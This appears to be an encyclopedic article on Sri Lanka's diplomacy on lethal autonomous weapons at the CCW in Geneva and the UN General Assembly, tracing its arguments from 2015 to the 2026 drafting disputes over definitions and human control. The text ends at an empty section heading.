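# Sri Lanka's position on lethal autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks and at the UN General Assembly

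## The weapons, the convention and Sri Lanka's place in it

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, or autonomous weapons) are weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Sri Lanka has spoken about them in international talks since 2015, and it wants a treaty that keeps human control over the use of force. In Geneva, it pursues that aim as a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. A Sri Lankan ambassador presided over the convention's annual meeting in 2015. Sri Lanka also pursues its aim at the UN General Assembly in New York, where it describes itself as a main sponsor of the resolutions on the subject.

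### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A loitering munition, for example, is a drone with a built-in warhead that flies to an area, waits for a target and then attacks it. The target may be found by an operator on the ground or by the drone's own sensors, and in the second case nobody has to look at the particular vehicle or person before the drone strikes. The Geneva talks are about weapons used in that second way.

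*What are LAWS?*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives older examples of autonomous weapons. A land mine works on its own once laid, and missile-defence and sentry systems can detect and engage targets automatically. A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence (AI), because a fixed sequence of rules can be enough. Nor does using AI automatically make a weapon autonomous. For example, a soldier may use image-recognition software to pick out objects on a screen and still make every decision themselves.

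This range helps explain why states have no agreed legal definition. A definition would settle which weapons a treaty covers, and a broad one could include air defences that armies already own. When the CCW's parties first met on the subject in 2014, France and the United States thought it premature to write one, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had held its own expert meeting that March, also noted in *Autonomous weapon systems* that no internationally agreed definition existed. In November 2026, UNODA still said there was none.

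Diplomats have instead worked with wording that the Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), which carries on the Geneva talks, has accepted only provisionally. The version in its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still fit this description if a person sets the parameters of the target beforehand. A loitering munition sent to hunt for any tank in a certain valley would therefore count, even though a human chose the valley and the type of target, but one that an operator steers onto a particular tank would not. Whether a pressure mine "identifies" anything is open to argument. Even a final version of the wording would bind no state until a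 treaty contained it.

Whatever the definition, states agree that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons. Three of its rules matter most here:

- **Distinction**: those who fight must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality**: they may not launch an attack if they should expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
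- **Precaution**: they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing means that reduce the harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to break the other two rules.

Governments disagree about whether these rules are enough. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new binding treaty because they consider existing law sufficient. The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told her that other states see a gap in accountability, because IHL places duties on states and individuals but not on machines. Opponents of a treaty can fairly reply that a commander who releases a weapon still has those duties. But proportionality depends on circumstances, which may change after the commander releases the weapon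 and before it picks its target.

### How the convention works

The CCW dates from 1980 and has been in force since December 1983. It aims to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention contains only general provisions, such as how a state joins and how the parties can add to it. The bans and restrictions are in five protocols, and a state can join the convention without accepting all of them. The party totals below come from UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025); "High Contracting Parties" is the convention's term for the states that have joined it.

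| Protocol | Subject | Parties, March 2025 | Sri Lanka |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body | 121 | Party |
| II, as amended in 1996 | Mines, booby traps and similar devices | 107 | Party |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 117 | Party |
| IV | Blinding laser weapons | 111 | Party |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | 99 | Not a party |

UNODA explains that Article 8 of the convention allows any party to propose a new protocol on weapons the existing protocols do not cover. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore be a sixth protocol, and the parties would not have to create a new organisation for it.

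The parties meet every year to take decisions, and every five years they hold a larger review conference on how the convention is working. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The meeting set the dates of the expert group's two sessions in 2026 and of that year's review conference.

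All these bodies decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision, including one to start negotiations. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* presents this as clearly important to states when they brought the subject to the CCW. The rule is attractive to a government that might one day face limits on its own weapons. It also affects drafting. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that in den Bosch planned, in early 2026, to take the expert group through its text one box at a time, without a general debate, and then to concentrate on the points where delegations diverged, any of which could have prevented agreement on the whole text.

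Consensus has nevertheless produced a ban on a new weapon before armies took it up. By the late 1980s, people were raising concerns at international meetings about lasers designed to blind soldiers. Sweden raised the matter, the ICRC gathered experts on it, and governments paid more attention as industry neared the ability to mass-produce the weapons. To avoid hampering other civilian and military uses of lasers, negotiators limited the ban to laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. Michael Matheson, who had led the American delegation in UN negotiations on conventional weapons, recalled at a 2022 webinar summarised by UNODA that this narrow scope helped to win over reluctant states. The parties adopted Protocol IV in 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban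 Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called it the first ban on a weapon before battlefield deployment since the prohibition of exploding bullets in 1868.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons like this precedent. At the same webinar, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch argued that states could again agree on rules without holding back peaceful technology. The comparison is limited, however, because a blinding laser has one effect, which a drafter can describe in a line, whereas autonomy is a way of choosing targets that many different weapons can share, some of them decades old. Despite the success of 1995, another speaker, the disarmament consultant Peter Herby, likened the consensus rule to the practice of Cold War talks on strategic weapons. He suggested that the CCW might now need another way of making decisions, and Wareham agreed.

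### The talks since 2014, and the other forum

The parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. France held the chair, and the meeting ran for four days in May 2014. Two more followed in 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2016, the Fifth Review Conference replaced the informal meetings with the expert group, which is open to every party and began work in 2017. In 2018 and 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which reaffirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons.

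In November 2023 the annual meeting renewed the group's mandate and made its task more specific; the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW's *Final report* (2025) quotes the text. From 2024 the group drafted a "set of elements", an outline of what an instrument might contain, without deciding whether that instrument would be legally binding. Diplomats called the draft the rolling text because the chair revised it from session to session. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to in den Bosch's statement to the committee preparing the review conference, transcribed by the United Nations (2026). The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that it ended on 21 November with a pledge of further discussions to develop new rules within two years, but without a mandate to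 negotiate a treaty.

All 193 UN members have a seat in the General Assembly, including roughly a third who are outside the CCW, such as Indonesia, Iran, Kenya and Thailand. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions before they go to the full Assembly. Both decide by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, whereas any party to the CCW can block a protocol in Geneva. But disarmament resolutions are recommendations that place no legal duty on the governments that vote for them, while in Geneva Sri Lanka could in principle obtain a binding protocol.

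States have two other ways to negotiate a treaty. The Assembly can vote to convene a conference to negotiate one, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Willing states can also negotiate among themselves outside the UN, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Any such treaty binds only the states that join it, which may not include those with the most advanced weapons. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if states could not agree in the CCW.

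### Sri Lanka's treaties and its two missions

Sri Lanka acceded to the CCW on 24 September 2004. The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* lists it as bound by Protocols I, II and III, the three that date from 1980. Sri Lanka (2022) told the First Committee that it was a party to every protocol except V. In November 2025 it was still not among the 99 parties to that protocol listed in the UN's register, *Protocole relatif aux restes explosifs de guerre*. Protocol V covers the clearance of unexploded munitions and help for their victims, so Sri Lanka's absence is curious when it has so much clearance of its own to do. Sri Lanka gave no reason in the 2022 statement.

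The need for clearance comes from the civil war between the government and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, a separatist group, which lasted from 1983 to 2009. Sri Lanka joined the CCW while the war was still going on. On the same day, it accepted an amendment that extends the convention to conflicts within a single state, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*. The amendment took effect for Sri Lanka in March 2005. When the cabinet approved accession, the foreign ministry stressed that the rules on mines were not a blanket ban and that the country could keep using mines, Lanka Business Online reported.

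Sri Lanka went further after the war. In 2017 it joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines outright, and on 24 August 2021 it destroyed the last 11,840 mines in its stockpile. It acceded to the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 1 March 2018, and its Permanent Mission to the United Nations said it did so in recognition of the long-term harm those weapons do (*Sri Lanka accedes to the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2018). Minister Chatura Perera said in October 2025 that Sri Lanka had released more than 254 square kilometres of confirmed hazardous land since 2010, as part of a total of 1,297 square kilometres, and that more than 900,000 displaced people had been able to return (*Statement by Minister Chatura Perera at the First Committee*, 2025). Sri Lanka hopes to be free of mines by 2028, though a halt in international funding has put that date in doubt.

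Sri Lanka objects to autonomous weapons but not to weapons in general. In both its 2022 and 2025 statements it defended the sovereign right of states to acquire conventional arms, and in 2022 it said the problem was the illicit flow of arms to terrorist groups and militias. Both times it also aligned itself with a statement by Indonesia on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries that began among states outside the two Cold War blocs. Unlike Sri Lanka, Indonesia is not a party to the CCW, so the movement's spokesman in the First Committee has no vote on a CCW protocol.

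Sri Lanka's mission in Geneva speaks for it on autonomous weapons at the CCW, and its mission in New York does so in the First Committee. The ambassador in Geneva, Himalee Arunatilaka, told the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024 that Sri Lanka "attaches great importance to the relevance of CCW" (*Statement by Her Excellency Himalee Arunatilaka*, 2024). Perera, at the New York mission, holds the diplomatic rank of minister and is not a member of the government. In the First Committee's debates on conventional weapons, Sri Lanka's diplomats have given autonomous weapons a paragraph in speeches that also cover small arms, ammunition and mines. The expert group in Geneva meets for a week at a time on autonomous weapons alone, and delegations there have to take positions on the wording of a text.

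## The 2015 presidency and Sri Lanka's first arguments

Sri Lanka's ambassador in Geneva, Ravinatha Aryasinha, presided over the CCW's annual meeting in November 2015, a year and a half after governments began discussing autonomous weapons there. The parties had chosen him by acclamation in November 2014 to succeed a Polish ambassador, according to the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2015) in Geneva. Sri Lanka first spoke about autonomous weapons between his selection and the 2015 meeting.

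### President and delegation

Aryasinha opened the expert meeting of 13–17 April 2015 as chair-designate. In remarks reported in Daily FT's *Ambassador Aryasinha opens 2015 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), he endorsed the description of these weapons as the next revolution in military affairs and said the CCW was flexible enough for both discussion and negotiation. But Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the meeting, according to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015). Biontino planned the week and, in his personal capacity, wrote the report on it. He asked eight ambassadors to run sessions, and Aryasinha ran one on international security (Wareham, *Report on Activities*, 2015).

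Under the mandate quoted by UNODA, the experts meeting that April were only to discuss the questions the technology raised, and the chair was to report on the discussion. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, found wide agreement that states should control the weapons but no consensus on how. At least a dozen states wanted a formal expert group next, while France preferred to renew the existing mandate. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, Aryasinha then led the consultations on the terms of the next mandate.

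The parties met on 12 and 13 November and agreed to hold another informal meeting in April 2016, again under Biontino. This time the experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work", which the Fifth Review Conference would consider that December. In UNODA's *CCW Meeting Takes Forward Mandate on Laws* (2015), Aryasinha calls the change "an important step forward" because it went beyond discussing the weapons' possible consequences. He describes the mandate as "requesting" recommendations, though the text only permitted them. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) describes widely divergent views at the meeting, but Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, credits Aryasinha with securing consensus on the new clause.

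As president, Aryasinha consulted, presided and looked for wording that nobody would block. In November, other diplomats argued Sri Lanka's own case. The Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2015) records that Samantha Jayasuriya, the deputy permanent representative, gave the national statement, and that Mafusa Lafir, a second secretary, spoke in the debate on autonomous weapons. Lafir wanted pre-emptive action on the weapons without restricting civilian or non-lethal military uses of the technology. The roles had been less separate in April, when Aryasinha both opened the meeting and made Sri Lanka's case against the weapons. He also asked for a stronger mandate when he opened the November debate, which a president can do without taking a side on a ban.

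### Whether Sri Lanka started the talks

Sri Lanka claimed more in 2022, when its deputy permanent representative in New York, Sugeeshwara Gunaratna, told the First Committee that his country had "initiated State level discussions" on autonomous weapons during its 2015 presidency (*Statement by Mr. Sugeeshwara Gunaratna*).

This is not literally true. By Wareham's count, 44 states spoke publicly about the weapons in multilateral meetings in 2013, about 20 of them at the Human Rights Council that May. In May 2014, 87 states attended the CCW's meeting, which Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, calls the first multilateral meeting ever held on the subject. Sri Lanka first spoke on 13 April 2015. Its own statement, reproduced in the Foreign Ministry's *Sri Lanka cautions that autonomous weapons could compel states to abandon restraint* (2015), refers to the "1st informal meeting" of the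 previous May.

The claim seems to have grown over time. In a speech before the expert group existed, the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka in New York said only that the country had had "the privilege to Chair" the 2015 meeting. In April 2018 Sri Lanka told the expert group that its presidency had paved the way "to enhance the mandate", which is accurate. In a press release that week, the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2018) in Geneva said the broadening of the mandate was "first initiated" under Aryasinha, and misdated his meeting to December 2016. Gunaratna described the broadening of the talks as their beginning.

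Read more generously, Gunaratna's statement may refer to November 2015, when 23 states joined the first discussion devoted to autonomous weapons at an annual meeting of the parties. It may also refer to the formal talks. Sri Lanka's diplomats distinguished the informal meetings, where invited academics opened each session, from the "State-driven formal process" they hoped an expert group would bring. The 2015 mandate helped produce that group, so Sri Lanka can claim some credit for the move from informal to formal talks, but the Review Conference that created the group met under Pakistan's presidency.

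### The case against the weapons

Aryasinha's statement of April 2015 contained six main arguments. Other delegations and invited experts answered most of them at that meeting or the next. Wareham recorded many of these exchanges, and some of the replies are known only from her paraphrase. She was an opponent of autonomous weapons and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

He first argued that autonomous weapons could lead to an arms race. If some states had them and used them against weaker opponents, others might abandon their own restraint. He compared this with nuclear weapons, where possession alone still threatens regional and global security. States do often arm because their rivals do, but limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure fissile material, while autonomy is largely software, and an autonomous drone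 may look just like a remotely piloted one.

Some states doubted that there were any lethal autonomous weapons to start an arms race over. Britain said such weapons "do not exist and may never exist", and no state at the 2015 meeting said it was pursuing them, though the United States and Israel kept the option open. Eneken Tikk-Ringas, an expert speaker in 2016, said that advanced capabilities are an important part of military deterrence. At the same session Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan speaking for the disarmament group Pugwash, cited past prohibitions that had helped prevent arms races.

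Aryasinha also expected rich countries to get the weapons first, which would widen a gap that had opened in the 1980s, when armies began to adopt information technology. According to Wareham's summary of a 2016 talk by Collin Koh on naval systems in the Asia-Pacific, Koh found that most nations could not afford them. His finding might reassure people who fear that the weapons will spread everywhere, but not the countries that cannot afford them.

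His next concern was that war would become easier to start, because a government that expects to lose few soldiers may attack more readily. Supporters of autonomy see the lower losses as a benefit. The United States told the 2015 meeting that the weapons could reduce risks to people in dangerous surroundings, and Canada asked about the dignity of those whose lives the weapons might save. Both sides could be right, because a weapon can save soldiers in each war and still make wars more frequent. Nobody at the meetings had evidence on which effect would be larger. His concern also applies to remotely piloted drones and long-range missiles, so it is a weak reason to single out autonomy.

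Aryasinha also warned that armed groups might obtain the weapons, or break into a state's systems and change their commands or targets. Sri Lanka had fought such a group for 26 years, although he did not mention the war. Iraq told the meeting that Islamic State had acquired armed drones on the black market. On security, the United States could point to its 2012 Defense Department policy, which it said set minimum safeguards, including measures against tampering. Such measures protect a state's own weapons from intruders but do not stop an armed group from buying or building its own. A treaty between states could do so only indirectly, by limiting what armed groups could buy or steal.

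The most developed replies concerned the law. Aryasinha said that autonomous weapons could make it harder to comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution, and that unanswered questions would leave a "crucial accountability gap". Israel answered that people would design, program and choose to deploy the weapons, and would be responsible for operating them lawfully. It added that prudent use "may even promote compliance" with the law. The U.S. delegation said in *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) that any use would have to comply with applicable law. In 2016 the United States cited greater precision and fewer civilian casualties.

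William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, two of the legal experts Biontino invited in 2015, rejected a pre-emptive ban and considered existing law sufficient. They favoured national weapons reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews. Sri Lanka responded to this argument in 2018, saying that without a common definition, each state would interpret the rules in its own way. It also doubted that a weapon could keep updating its estimate of civilian damage throughout a fast-changing mission.

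In its answer, Israel identified the people who ought to be responsible but did not explain how a court would connect them to a strike that none of them foresaw. Testing could support or refute the claim about precision for a particular weapon and setting. But in 2015, both that claim and Sri Lanka's fear that the weapons would be less precise were forecasts about weapons that most governments said did not exist.

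Finally, Aryasinha asked whether a machine should make the ultimate decision about a person's life. He quoted the Martens Clause in the CCW's preamble, which leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. He said states should therefore be wary of allowing "any level of autonomy" in the use of weapons.

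Greece was uneasy about machines that kill but asked what legal basis a ban would have if the weapons could fully comply with the law, and it doubted that the Martens Clause was enough. Israel denied that a machine operating as people programmed it makes any decision of its own. Better precision does not answer Aryasinha's objection, because a machine that aims well is still choosing whom to kill. His objection will probably seem weak to people who judge weapons mainly by how many civilians they kill, though that number will matter little to those who think a person is owed a human decision.

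### Peaceful uses, and a ban as an option

In the same statement, according to Sri Lanka's Foreign Ministry, Aryasinha said any regulation should protect the benefits of robotics in rescue work, mine clearance, farming and health. Sri Lanka had a practical interest in mine clearance. That November, Jayasuriya said the country had faced an estimated 1.3 million mines, improvised bombs and other unexploded devices, affecting more than 640 villages. His list of peaceful uses also included intelligence and logistics, which are as often military as civilian. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who addressed the meeting, said a ban on the weapons would not hold back beneficial uses of AI.

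Aryasinha cited the ban on blinding lasers as a success to learn from. He asked for talks on autonomous weapons to continue, "including the option of pre-emptive ban", but did not call for a ban himself. Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan called for one outright, and Wareham grouped Sri Lanka with Croatia and Ireland, which wanted only to keep the possibility open. Aryasinha also asked for clarity about the "limited circumstances" in which states might seek to use the weapons. That request is hard to reconcile with being wary of any autonomy, and it suggests that Sri Lanka had not yet settled what it wanted.

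### The call for a treaty in April 2016

A year later, at the third expert meeting, Sri Lanka made a clearer request. Aryasinha called on states to negotiate a legally binding instrument "that regulates the use of autonomous technology", according to a 12 April release by the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2016). He did not ask for negotiations to start at once, but wanted the Review Conference to first appoint an expert group "with an initial discussion mandate".

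Aryasinha said the question was how much autonomy in a weapon the law could accept, not simply whether to ban the technology. He also argued that the CCW's credibility was at stake, and that countries of the global South should take a larger part because they had less access to the technology and were more likely to suffer from it. Five states joined the call for a pre-emptive ban that week, bringing the total to 14 by Wareham's count, but Sri Lanka was not among them.

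The experts used the permission they had gained in November to recommend that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" an expert group, although Russia thought more formal discussions premature. In December 2016 Lafir supported the group on Sri Lanka's behalf. She said that many governments had promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons, but that precursors of these weapons already existed (Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka, 2016).

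### National policy

Aryasinha ended his 2015 statement by calling for national debates and policies as well as international talks. Sri Lanka's later speeches show little sign of either at home. In 2018 it suggested that the expert group compare the language of "different national defense doctrines", but did not mention one of its own. In June 2026, at UN discussions on military AI in Geneva, the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2026) asked for binding rules on human control from design to decommissioning. It called the Article 36 reviews insufficient and "voluntary and non-binding", although states that have joined the protocol are obliged to carry them out. Neither that statement nor *General Remarks by Sri Lanka* (Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka, 2026) describes a Sri Lankan law, military doctrine or review procedure for such weapons.

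Sri Lanka's diplomats did not describe a national policy on these weapons, but its defence ministry may well have one. Other governments did discuss their positions in Geneva. Finland said in 2015 that it had begun an internal process to decide its own. In 2016 the Netherlands announced that it would not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control, and promised to review that policy in five years.

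## What Sri Lanka wants a treaty to say

Sri Lanka first called for a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2016 but said little about what it should contain. Rodrigo (2019), in *74th Session of the United Nations General Assembly*, told the First Committee on Sri Lanka's behalf that states needed a binding framework with "meaningful human control as its central thrust". Meaningful human control means that people keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon to be responsible for each use of force. Sri Lanka's diplomats in Geneva have since tried to specify how much is enough, and by September 2026 they were arguing over individual words.

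### From a principle to limits

At the expert group's meeting of September 2020, Sri Lanka (2020) said autonomous weapons could not comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. It argued that a person can weigh these in a particular place and moment, and that nobody should expect a machine to do the same. It also invoked human rights law, because governments might use the technology outside armed conflict. It treated the group's eleven guiding principles as a starting point and asked for an instrument with clear limits and "positive obligations", or things states must do.

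Sri Lanka made its most demanding proposals in May 2023. The group's draft report listed limits on how long, how widely and on what scale an autonomous weapon could operate. Sri Lanka welcomed these limits and asked for three more: that armies use the weapons only where there were no civilians or civilian objects, that the operator have adequate awareness of the situation, and that someone supervise the weapon continuously after activation, since an operator who is not watching cannot know when to switch it off. The first of these would confine the weapons to places like the open sea or empty desert, where few land wars take place. Sri Lanka also wanted to delete "where appropriate" from the paragraph on limits, because the limits should hold at all times, and "where necessary" from the clause on deactivation.

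In March 2024 Sri Lanka widened the range of activities it wanted a treaty to cover, listing experimentation, design, manufacture and transfer as well as use. In August it told the group that it had sent its views to the UN Secretary-General for his report on the subject. In the same speech it quoted Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan judge at the International Court of Justice, who held that humanitarian law applies even to weapons "as yet un-visualized". It also said that existing law was not designed for the complexities of autonomous weapons. The two claims are compatible, because a general rule can apply to every weapon without specifying what a commander should do with one that picks its own targets.

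By March 2026 the delegations had a detailed draft, and Sri Lanka (2026) commented on it clause by clause. It wanted to restore the requirement that the effects of these weapons be "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable", because engineers often cannot trace how a machine-learning system reached its result. It also objected to an exception in the December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS. Under that draft, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL, but could keep a minimum quantity for training and for developing countermeasures. Sri Lanka replied that inspectors could not count software or verify that it had been destroyed, and that it was harder to see a humanitarian purpose in keeping such weapons than in keeping anti-personnel mines. An army can use a few mines to train people to clear them,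 though an army that expects to face autonomous drones also has a reason to study one.

### Prohibit or regulate

Sri Lanka has varied between calling for autonomous weapons to be regulated and calling for them to be prohibited. Rodrigo spoke of "regulatory norms" in 2019. In 2020 Sri Lanka wanted limits "both prohibitive and permissive", depending on what states could agree. In March 2024 it called prohibition "the ultimate expectation" and asked for regulation of existing autonomous weapons. At the UN Disarmament Commission in New York, Sri Lanka's *General Exchange of Views* (2025) supported a treaty to "regulate their development and use" and did not mention a ban. In March 2026 its delegation in Geneva looked forward to an instrument "to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems". Later that week it asked for an explicit prohibition on weapons that were inconsistent with IHL and used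 without human control and judgement.

Most of this fits what delegates call the two-tier approach, in which a treaty bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Sri Lanka also said in 2020 and again in 2024 that no autonomous weapon can comply with the principle of distinction. That legal argument fits the approach less well, because it would leave no autonomous weapons to regulate. By September 2026 Sri Lanka wanted an unconditional ban on weapons designed to target people and strict human control over the others, which is a narrower position and easier to defend.

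### The definition, and a ban on targeting people

The expert group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair, In den Bosch, had circulated a draft report in July and suggested changes to it in August. Delegates mostly argued about those changes. The paragraph numbers below follow his August suggestions. Delegates read out much of the draft wording during the meetings, and the United Nations published machine transcripts of them.

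Paragraph 25, as a South African delegate read it out in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), defined the weapons in nearly the same words as the December 2025 draft. Sri Lanka (2026) supported the paragraph and opposed any change that would narrow it. In March it had also supported putting "identify" back into the definition, although the ICRC and others feared that an extra function would exclude some weapons. Sri Lanka answered them by stating that setting a target profile in advance does not take a weapon out of the definition.

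Sri Lanka largely got what it wanted on this point. According to the United Nations, on 4 September in den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also recorded that a weapon falls outside the definition if people have chosen either a single target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

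Sri Lanka then argued that a definition was not enough. It called for an explicit ban on weapons "designed to directly target humans" to prevent "digital dehumanization", the reduction of people to data that a machine acts on. The July draft contained no such ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed wording for one in its August paper, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The proposal would forbid autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. This wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines, which Sri Lanka joined in 2017.

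The ICRC's reasons were more practical than Sri Lanka's. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, since wounded or surrendering soldiers are no longer lawful targets. It also warned that police might adopt the weapons. Its wording would still allow a drone to destroy a tank and kill the crew, because the drone's target is the tank. This makes the rule workable but only partly meets the moral objection that a machine should not decide who dies. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also favoured a ban but said it could wait for negotiations.

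### Judgement before control

The July draft required "human judgement and control", which in den Bosch changed in August to "control and human judgment". The United Nations transcript of 1 September records his explanation that several delegations found "human" before "control" unclear. The United States welcomed the change, saying that the group had never agreed on the term "human control" and that weapons had included automated controls for decades.

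Sri Lanka asked for the original order to be restored, partly because applying the law requires reasoning. Someone has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, tell fighters from civilians and recognise a surrender, and Sri Lanka said machines could not do this. In its view, control is the means of carrying out a person's judgement.

The second reason came from criminal law. A war crimes conviction depends on what the accused intended and knew (*mens rea*). Sri Lanka argued that if control is only a technical exercise, a court will find it very hard to hold a commander responsible for an algorithm's failure. Requiring the commander to make a judgement gives the court a decision to examine.

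That is a good argument for requiring a human judgement, but both versions required one. Putting "judgement" first would not by itself change anyone's criminal liability. Pakistan made a stronger objection that afternoon, recorded by the United Nations, that if the text attaches "human" only to "judgement", a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. Norway was also sceptical of the new order but could accept it if the rest of the package made the human role clear.

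### Directly or indirectly

In den Bosch also added a sentence to paragraph 36, under which people would exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of an attack that it would comply with IHL. Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a "critical legal loophole" that would let a machine attack without active real-time supervision and could reduce human control to programming the weapon before the mission.

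Some of Sri Lanka's usual allies took a less strict position. The ICRC told the same meeting that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, because the requirement is to control its effects in a specific attack. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, agreed that human control "does not mean constant direct control". Norway wanted this written into the text.

Sri Lanka then softened its position. It said it understood "the practical aspects of exercising human control in real operations", whether direct or indirect, and welcomed other delegations' compromise proposals. Ireland had made one that morning, which Norway extended. Norway's version allowed indirect control, but people would have to "retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments" while the system operated, including when changing circumstances required a new judgment.

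### Operational context and feasibility

Paragraph 37 listed factors that affect how people exercise control, including the "operational context" and the weapon's capabilities. Sri Lanka feared that armies would invoke the context to lower the standard during a fight, so it wanted the core of human control to be a mandatory baseline. Canada, by contrast, said that context determines the level of control required. Stop Killer Robots suggested that the level should always be sufficient but that the measures used to achieve it can vary.

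Two days later, a revised draft added the words "as feasible" to this paragraph, which had been renumbered 36. Sri Lanka found it "difficult" to agree. It said that making control depend on what is feasible in an operational context would turn a legal duty into a preference, and that an army could defend an unmonitored attack by saying that monitoring was unfeasible in intense fighting. It asked the chair, Robert in den Bosch, to reconsider, "possibly by deleting" the phrase.

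Sri Lanka had made much the same objection to "where appropriate" in 2023. In March 2026 it had also objected to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft, saying that in a very fast attack "appropriate" could come to mean no human intervention at all. Each time, it expected armies to use the qualifier when people most needed the rule. But "feasible" is an established term in the law of armed conflict, while "where appropriate" has no fixed meaning. Protocol III of the CCW, which binds Sri Lanka, defines feasible precautions as those practicable given all the circumstances at the time. A lawyer could therefore test a claim that supervision was not feasible, although the army making the claim would hold most of the evidence.

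### One drone under two wordings

Suppose a commander sends a loitering drone over a valley for two hours to attack any military truck it finds. Reconnaissance has shown no civilians on the road. After an hour, families fleeing the fighting drive into the valley, some of them in old army trucks.

Paragraph 25 covers this drone because the commander chose only a category of target. A ban on targeting people would not cover the drone, since it looks for vehicles, but would if the commander had told it to look for men carrying rifles.

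Under the wording Sri Lanka preferred, someone would have to supervise a drone attack in real time. If families entered the valley under attack, that person could see them and call it off. If the enemy jammed the radio link, the army could not let the drone carry on alone. Sri Lanka's 2023 proposal would go further and rule out using the drone at all once civilians had entered the valley.

Under the weaker wording, the commander could control the drone indirectly by setting the area, the time and the type of target. They would have to determine that the anticipated effects were lawful, and they could do so based on what they knew at launch. The wording would not clearly require anyone to be watching an hour later. If jamming had cut the link, the commander could argue that no further control was feasible.

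IHL would still protect the families, because the duty of constant care requires the commander to reconsider when circumstances change. Norway therefore objected that in den Bosch's sentence could suggest that a decision before activation is always enough. But the duty does little for the families if the commander cannot see them or reach the drone. The draft also listed the ability to deactivate a weapon among its measures of control. The ICRC considered all those measures necessary, while Israel regarded them as examples that an army may use where they help.

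Norway's compromise would probably settle this case in the families' favour without requiring anyone to watch a screen for two hours. The commander could do other things, but would need a way to learn of the change and stop the drone. A shorter mission would also make such a change less likely.

### The case for existing law

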